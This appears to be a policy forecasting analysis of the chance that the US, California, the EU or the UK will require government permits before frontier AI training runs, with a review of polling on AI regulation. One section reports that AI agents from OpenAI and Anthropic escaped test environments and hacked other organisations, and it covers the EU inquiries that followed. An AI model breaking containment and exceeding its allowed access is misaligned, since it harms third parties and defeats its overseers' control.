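Sacks argued that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) summarises in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He is partly right, since no law stops a developer from postponing its next training run. But he overlooks the companies' main difficulty: a developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to those that don't. A binding rule would remove that risk, at least among American companies. Sacks also regards some of the proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Permits are more open to this objection than most rules, because large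 companies can afford applications and delays that might ruin a small one.

Trump's case rests on competition and on trust in the companies. On the day of the Accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu adds that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters it was very hard to have outsiders "get into these models" because they are so complex. He expects people to use the models for good and law enforcement to catch those who don't.

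A better-designed permit would not answer Trump's objections. He opposes slowing down and doubts that outsiders can assess the models, and a permit would require both a slowdown and outside assessment. Something would have to change his view of the danger, as seems to have happened on a small scale with Mythos. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the Accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The administration can therefore point to the Accord when anyone asks for more, at least until a signatory visibly breaks it.

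### Whether a president could require permits by order

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could make companies slow down "today with essentially no further preparation". Its simplest option is to make them use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Auditors with access to the companies' systems could check this. A later option would let companies use AI for research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

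This claim is mainly about what officials could enforce, not what they have the legal authority to do. It is plausible as a claim about enforcement because only a handful of companies are involved. The AI Futures Project concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and an agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. None of the options is a permit in the sense used here, although a pause would become one if officials lifted it one training run at a time.

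A president's order has legal force only if a statute or the Constitution supports it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Truman had argued that a strike would endanger the troops, but the Court held that he needed authority from Congress.

To require permits, a president would most likely use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. President Biden used the Act's power to collect information when he imposed a reporting duty in his 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). A permit requirement would need a stronger power, and the Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and set conditions on their allocation, to promote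 the national defence. A president could argue that large computing clusters are facilities and that their use can be conditioned on federal approval of each large run.

There are serious objections to this reading:

- Congress wrote the Act to make sure that the military gets what it needs. Using it to stop companies from producing something would turn it to a very different purpose.
- To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.
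- In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for regulatory decisions of great economic and political significance. A licensing system for the AI industry would almost certainly qualify, and the Act never mentions one.
- Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so Congress could let the power lapse.

Export controls are legally firmer, but they govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, not training itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The rule restricted where a company could send a model but left it free to train one, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Officials could make a training run harder by limiting foreign employees' access to the model,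 but a company with enough American staff could go ahead. The president's emergency economic powers have a similar limit, because they depend on a foreign interest in the transaction.

A company could ask a court to suspend a permit order within days, and on this analysis it would have a good chance of succeeding. Companies that want a slower pace might not sue, but any other developer covered by the order could. A wartime emergency would strengthen the government's case, because judges tend to defer to the president on national security. Without such an emergency, a permit order would probably bind companies only briefly.

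A permit order would also be easy to revoke. Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Trump signed a permit order in 2028, his successor could cancel it in January 2029 without a vote or a hearing. A formal regulation is harder to revoke, since an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and justify the change. But creating a regulation requires the same steps and often takes more than a year, so a president who took office in January 2029 would struggle to finish one before the enactment test closes.

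About 1 percent seems right for the rest of Trump's term, given how plainly he has refused. For 2029, the estimate for Congress assumed a 50 percent chance of a president and majorities open to a strict AI law. Such a president would usually prefer a statute to an order that the courts might strike down, so the chance of choosing an order and issuing it in time may be 2 percent:

0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01

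This gives roughly 2 percent for executive action over the whole period, leaving aside a major AI incident, as the estimate for Congress did.

### What the states require

California came closest to regulating the start of a training run with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and ensure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

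However, no official would have had to approve the safety plan, so a developer could have started a run as soon as it believed it had met its duties. The state attorney general could have sued afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even this bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same objection would apply to any permit requirement with a compute threshold.

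A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires developers to publish the safety frameworks described earlier, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report serious risks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot stop a training run on the grounds that the developer's framework is inadequate.

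New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

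In both states, the legislature passed a bill with limits on dangerous models, and a Democratic governor insisted on transparency instead. None of the prominent state bills of 2026 appears to require approval before training. Duball says the states are focusing on chatbots and automated decisions. The proposal closest to a licence is New York's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel first introduced in 2023. It would license "high-risk" AI systems but has no compute threshold for training runs, and it has not become law.

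### Whether California could act before Washington

California has several advantages over Congress. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of its legislature, and ending debate in its senate does not take a 60 percent vote. SB 1047 went from introduction to the governor's desk in about seven months. If a legislator introduced a permit bill in early 2027, the governor could sign it by October and it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than a year before the next president takes office. Newsom cannot run again, so a new governor would decide whether to sign the bill. The state is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement would plausibly be enough for some of its proposals.

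The history of SB 1047 suggests that the governor is the main obstacle. Democrats have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, but the legislature has not overridden one since 1979. Any governor would have to weigh the risk that AI companies move jobs and tax revenue elsewhere.

A California permit would also have limited reach, because many of the largest computing clusters are in other states. California could make the permit a condition of selling a model to Californians. In 2023 the Supreme Court let the state apply a similar condition to pork from farms elsewhere, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. But a developer could argue that California was in effect regulating computation in Texas or Tennessee, and the Trump administration would probably support the developer. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state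 AI laws. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would probably void the permit requirement.

If a California permit requirement survived all this, it could slow the leading developers as much as a federal one, since none of them would want to give up the state's market. A forecaster who allowed only for federal law would miss that delay. The requirement would also give the companies a much stronger reason to seek a federal law that overrides state laws.

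## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has binding rules for the largest AI models, and they apply from the start of training, but no developer needs approval to begin a run. The UK has no such law, and its business secretary argued against one on 6 December 2026. Barring a major AI incident, the chance of a permit requirement before 2030 is perhaps 1 percent in the EU and 2 percent in the UK. The EU probably couldn't adopt one in time. The UK could pass a law within days, but its government doesn't want one, and a British permit would cover very few training runs.

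### What a developer owes under the AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU, and its provider takes on extra duties. The Commission can adjust the threshold itself, and can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a small but powerful model would be automatically exempt.

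A developer's first duty can arise before training. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run, because companies have planned and reserved their computing power by then. An estimate above 10^25 starts the Act's two-week notice period, and the notice must include the estimate and how it was made. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and planned safeguards do not count in its favour. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

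A developer could even finish the run before its notice was due. At 35 percent efficiency, the 100,000 H800 chips from the earlier example would complete 10^25 operations in just over three days.

During training, the developer must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run and expects more thorough checks before key decisions. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risks include those from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. The developer must also evaluate the model and protect it and its physical infrastructure against attack.

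The same duties continue once training ends. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also keep its technical documentation up to date and publish a summary of the training data. It can show compliance by following an official code of practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

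### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers for enforcing these duties, which escalate in sequence:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

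A developer that refuses any of these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and use its powers where talks are not enough. If a developer offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to make that promise binding.

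None of this amounts to a permit, because developers can carry out a training run without a decision from the Commission. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The evaluation takes time and can't happen until there is a model to evaluate.

The Commission might try to stretch its powers to cover a run in progress. Since it treats pretraining as part of a model's life, it could argue that pausing the run would reduce the risk. Nobody has tested this argument. Even if it succeeded, the Commission would only gain the power to block a run.

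### How the research exemption bears on training

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that a separate article puts such activities outside the Act altogether. A broad reading would exempt all training runs, since each takes place before its model reaches the market.

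The European Commission reads the exemption more narrowly, holding that a company that later sells a model in the EU must meet the duties from the start of pretraining. It is less clear which duties apply if the company never sells the model. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital makes no exception for models used only internally. But recitals are not legally binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

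This gap matters for forecasts because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. The Act is also far from a permit law, because it follows the pattern of product safety rules, which apply when a product is sold. A permit would have to apply to the training itself, whether or not the company ever sold the result. EU law already requires authorisation before a clinical trial can start, so lawmakers would have a precedent, but they would have to rewrite the exemption as well as add a permit.

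### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of the Act's reach came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that Commission officials were in talks with the companies by 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

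Anthropic and OpenAI also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. It also cites a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

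The most likely result is binding promises from the companies about how they contain and test their models. The Commission could also fine them. Withdrawing a model from the market seems much less likely, since the incidents happened before release and the companies have reason to cooperate. None of these outcomes would require the companies to get approval for their next training run.

The inquiries could affect the chance of a permit mainly by exposing the limits of the current law. If the companies win on the research exemption, the Commission will have a strong reason to propose narrowing it, which is also the first change a permit law would need. Critics already want the rules to apply earlier. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that Brussels learned of one escape "from a corporate blog". In the same article, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life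 Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for "preventive action". But faster incident reports and access to internal tests would address most of that criticism without a permit.

Timing is a problem here too. The Commission's first investigations under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, took about 13 months from opening to decision. At that pace, a case opened this winter would end in early 2028, not counting any appeal.

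### How long an EU permit would take

An EU law normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission publishes a proposal. The European Parliament and the national governments can ask for one, but they cannot start the process themselves.
2. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, each settle their position and then negotiate a common text.
3. The Parliament approves the text by a majority. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 governments must agree, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

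The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. At the same pace, a permit law proposed in January 2027 would enter into force in May 2030. The enactment test requires only final adoption, which took 37 months for the AI Act, so the permit law would pass the test in February 2030. To meet the deadline at that pace, the Commission would have had to publish its proposal by the end of November 2026, and it has not published one.

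The practical deadline is probably spring 2029, when the outgoing Parliament will hold its last votes before the June election. A new Commission normally takes office late in the year, so a proposal still unfinished in April would have little chance of adoption by December. The Act's original text set its first full review for August 2029, after those votes.

The AI Act is a slow example, though. It covered everything from toys to police cameras, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through, after the release of ChatGPT. A short amendment could move much faster, as two other laws show:

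| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 37 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | Under 8 months |
| EU Digital COVID Certificate | March 2021 | June 2021 | 3 months |

The COVID certificate shows what the EU can do in an emergency that most governments see the same way. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is a better comparison because it amended the AI Act. If the Commission proposed a permit as an amendment in 2028, and that amendment moved as fast as the Omnibus, the EU could adopt it before the elections.

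But the Omnibus had two advantages that a permit would lack. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, which gave lawmakers a fixed deadline. The Omnibus was also meant mainly to make compliance easier, which companies and many governments wanted, whereas a permit would increase their burden.

The Commission also could not use its own powers to require approval before training. It can change the compute threshold without a new law, but the EU treaties limit such powers to non-essential parts of a law, and an approval requirement would be essential by any reading.

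### What the Omnibus shows about political direction

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission agreed to cut back parts of the Act to improve competitiveness, and that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. A permit requirement that delayed American companies would invite retaliation from Trump, at least until January 2029.

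The Omnibus also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, so it is not a general retreat from regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission is also adding 38 people to the AI Office. Lawmakers seem willing to relax rules for ordinary uses of AI while strengthening supervision of the most powerful models.

That favours more supervision of the kind the Act already provides, and the Commission has only just begun to use its powers. It will probably want to see how they work before asking for a permit. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it proposes new limits on training by the middle of 2028, a 20 percent chance that such a proposal requires prior approval, and a 40 percent chance that the EU then adopts it in time:

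0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.008

The result is slightly under 1 percent. The first figure matters most, and it could change quickly if a court or the Commission's lawyers concluded that the Act does not cover internal testing.

### The British bill that never appeared

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election that July. Two weeks later, the new government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. Ministers then held the legislation back in 2025, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

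In October 2026 the government, now under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, appeared to be moving towards AI legislation again. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI systems that evade human control. It would also look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses.

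Days later the government proposed a new clause for that bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On that description, it would put the UK on the mandatory testing rung of the ladder, with the government able to run the tests itself. It would not require anyone to get approval before training, but ministers can often use broad powers to add duties by regulation, without a new act of Parliament.

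In the latest statement, however, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main reason was that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. He also argued that a British law could achieve only a limited amount because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

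This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's promise or with the clause. The simplest explanation is that ministers disagree. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described a government struggling to decide how far its rules should go. But the disagreement is about testing and incident reports, and neither minister has suggested a training permit.

### Testing by invitation

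The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. A developer can decline to share a model, choose not to report an incident, or release a model that AISI considers dangerous.

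Officials fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. The fear is reasonable, since companies do sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new image-processing model from the EU. But the EU's recent experience suggests that legal powers can also help secure access. In the months before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In September, with those powers in place, the EU's cybersecurity agency received two frontier models for testing within days of each other. Access to one of them had taken months to negotiate, so the powers may not be the only reason it was granted.

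A company can comply with a testing duty at modest cost, but it could respond to a permit requirement by training elsewhere. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against permits than against the testing law he was rejecting.

### Pressure from Parliament

By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group, for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes has twice introduced a bill to create an AI authority. The Lords passed the first version in 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament closed for the election. MPs can also submit early day motions, which collect signatures in support of a cause but almost never lead to a debate. Such efforts can show ministers how much support an idea has, but they rarely lead to legislation without the government's help.

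The committee's report is probably the most important of these efforts. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including weak controls on training and internal use before release and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also supports a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so the government can't dismiss it as the work of opponents. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027.

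Controls on training could mean a permit, but could equally mean security standards or a duty to contain a model while testing it. The committee also wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety, which would answer the objection that no country can act alone. If the convention required permits, Britain would probably be among the first countries to enact them. But a G20 agreement would need the support of the United States and China, and the Trump administration has refused anything similar at home.

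### Why Britain could act quickly, and why it would matter little

A British government with a majority controls both the executive and the House of Commons. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024. The government decides which bills the Commons debates and when, and a bill needs only a simple majority to pass. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it does not block bills that carry out promises in the governing party's manifesto.

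Parliament can pass a law in a single day when the government insists, as it did on 12 April 2025 with a law that let ministers order steel companies to keep their blast furnaces running. Reynolds, then business secretary, introduced it. Contested technology laws take much longer. The Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites, took 19 months from introduction to final approval. Even at that pace, a permit bill introduced in early 2027 would become law in the autumn of 2028, before the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

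Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that Parliament passes some binding law on frontier developers before 2030, and a 5 percent chance that such a law requires approval before training:

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

The 40 percent figure accounts for the possibility that the clause in the cyber bill becomes law despite Reynolds's comments. The 5 percent figure is low because even the committee did not include the lack of a permit system in its list of ten gaps.

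A British permit law would probably delay very little AI development. The committee notes that companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but if the law applied only to training runs on British soil, its parent company, like any other developer, could avoid it by training in another country.

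Britain could instead ban the sale of models trained without a permit. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has that legal power, but a company facing months of delay might give up British customers for a while, as Reynolds fears. A rule that applied only to sales would also fail the enactment test, because the training run itself would remain legal.

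### The two routes compared

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Notification, testing and risk duties above 10^25 operations | No law on frontier models |
| Who must want a permit | The Commission, most governments and the Parliament | The government |
| Time a contested technology law took | 37 months (AI Act) | 19 months (Online Safety Act) |
| Fastest example | 3 months | 1 day |
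| Next election | June 2029 | By August 2029 |
| Effect on training abroad | Large if tied to sales in the EU | Small |
| Chance before 2030 | About 1 percent | About 2 percent |

The UK is more likely than the EU to require permits for large training runs because only one government would have to change its mind. A new prime minister or a frightening incident could lead to a bill within weeks, while the EU would still need at least 15 governments to agree. The EU is ahead in expertise, since its AI Office already receives notices of planned runs and could use many of the same staff to review permit applications.

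An EU permit requirement would matter far more to a forecast than a British one. Few leading developers would want to give up a market of about 450 million people, so if the EU made a permit a condition of sale, American companies might apply for one even for runs in Texas. A British requirement would pass the enactment test if it banned unapproved runs on British soil, even if no developer applied for a permit. A forecaster who treats every enactment as a delay would therefore overstate the effect of the British requirement.

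## What polls show and how far opinion moves law

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, and surveys in Britain and Germany also show support for them. But pollsters rarely ask whether a government should have to approve a training run before it starts. AI also ranks low among the issues that decide how people vote. Public support for stricter rules makes some kind of AI law more likely, but the polls give little reason to raise the estimated probability of a permit requirement.

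### What Americans say about rules, testing and bans

Support is steady when pollsters ask about regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Neither question mentions a specific rule, so people who favored regulation could have had in mind anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to a moratorium.

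Most people also want AI companies to go more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent of respondents and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same week, gave adults four options for what companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

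The most detailed questions about specific rules come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results of an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June:

- 71 percent supported a bill requiring companies to test the most powerful systems before release, and 13 percent opposed it.
- 65 percent wanted the government to review these models before release in every case, and 22 percent preferred a voluntary review.
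- 68 percent preferred a formal safety review like the one for new drugs, and 20 percent preferred to rely mostly on the companies' own tests.

All three questions are about finished models, so they measure support for mandatory testing or a release veto.

Three other questions come closer to describing a permit. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The question doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration, so a company's own report might satisfy some of those who agreed. Another question proposed a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and support depended heavily on the alternative offered.

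The third comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. This includes the 30 percent of all adults surveyed who chose "never". Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was the second most popular approach, and regulating it like software was third. But respondents rated each approach separately, so many must have supported both.

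None of these surveys asks whether a training run should need a public authority's approval. A good question would name the authority, state that the run could not begin without its approval, and mention the likely delay. The table shows the closest question for each kind of rule.

| Rule | Closest question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | Has the government done too little or too much? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% too little | 8% too much |
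| Mandatory testing | Require safety tests before release? (AI Policy Institute) | 71% | 13% |
| Release veto | Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight? (AI Policy Institute) | 68% | 20% |
| Training permit | None | – | – |
| Moratorium | Ban more powerful systems for now, or require guardrails? (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |

### Britain and the EU

British polls show similar majorities. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of more than 2,300 adults for the advocacy group ControlAI, 87 percent said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent would ban AI smarter than humans. A survey published that March by two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful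 AI product. The safety requirement and the power to stop a product both apply after training.

The EU's own polling provides even less evidence about permits. A Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025 found that 84 percent of Europeans thought AI needed careful management, but the survey was about AI at work.

The best evidence on Europe comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the US, the UK and Germany. They showed each person pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and asked which one the person preferred. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the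 researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56 percent of the time versus 44. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, where people also preferred government control to company control. In the full sample, however, the preference for government control was only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety, so strong support for safety does not imply equally strong support for government permits. In the US, Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

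### How wording moves the answers

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, they preferred the ban by 63 percent to 17. When the choice was between almost the same ban and mandatory "guardrails", they preferred the guardrails by 66 percent to 21. The same people answered both questions, so 42 points of support for the ban depended on the alternative. The guardrails option was also unusually attractive because under it, models would neither help people make bioweapons nor evade human control. Its wording left out that developers may not know how to guarantee this.

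Data centres show the same pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning new local data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative included rules. Those rules included job protections such as retraining, so the poll cannot show how much of the drop came from concern about jobs. Concern about jobs probably contributed, since about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

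Adding arguments to the question seems to matter less. In April 2023 YouGov randomly split Americans into three groups and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favour, and 60 percent with arguments on both sides. The random split makes the comparison fair, but the poll is old and the pause it asked about was short.

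Mentioning China has a larger effect, though not enough to reverse the majority. When the America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people to consider the threat of China leading the world in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 percent. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

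But opponents of a permit bill would bring up China for months, whereas survey respondents see it mentioned once. Opponents could also advertise the benefits of AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI.

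Asking people whether they would accept slower AI development is a similarly weak test of their support for safety rules, because most respondents lose nothing by accepting it and many already want it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A Gallup poll in spring 2025 found that 80 percent would keep rules for safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development.

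Leaving out a "not sure" option can make opinions look firmer than they are. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49 percent wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included a "not sure" option. In that poll, 55 percent were in favor, 26 percent were opposed, and 19 percent were unsure. The questions differ in other ways, but some of the Fox respondents probably had no real opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, a third of adults were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. Even fewer people probably have a settled view on when in a model's development an agency should approve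 it.

An advocacy sponsor does not seem to change the basic result. Annenberg is a university centre and Navigator has ties to the Democrats, yet their figures for support for more regulation are within two points of each other. Sponsors have more influence over what they ask and which results they promote. For example, the AI Policy Institute wrote in a report heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the same report puts Republican support at 61 percent for government-led safety standards and 49 percent for coordination with allies. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told lawmakers in an April 2026 memo that voters "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". That phrase combines regulation, which is popular, with prohibition, which loses badly when voters can choose between the two.

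### How often majorities get the laws they want

The best-known study of this question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent Americans, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

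Proposed policy changes with narrow majority support happened about 30 percent of the time, and those with 80 percent support about 43 percent of the time, so even very popular proposals failed more often than not. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's opinion had almost no independent effect.

In the strongest reply to that last finding, *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. The two groups agree so often that it is hard to separate their influence, and ordinary voters may matter more than Gilens and Page concluded.

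This reply is convincing about who has influence, but it doesn't make popular proposals more likely to pass. The 43 percent figure is a simple count, and it is low mainly because US institutions make any change difficult, including permits.

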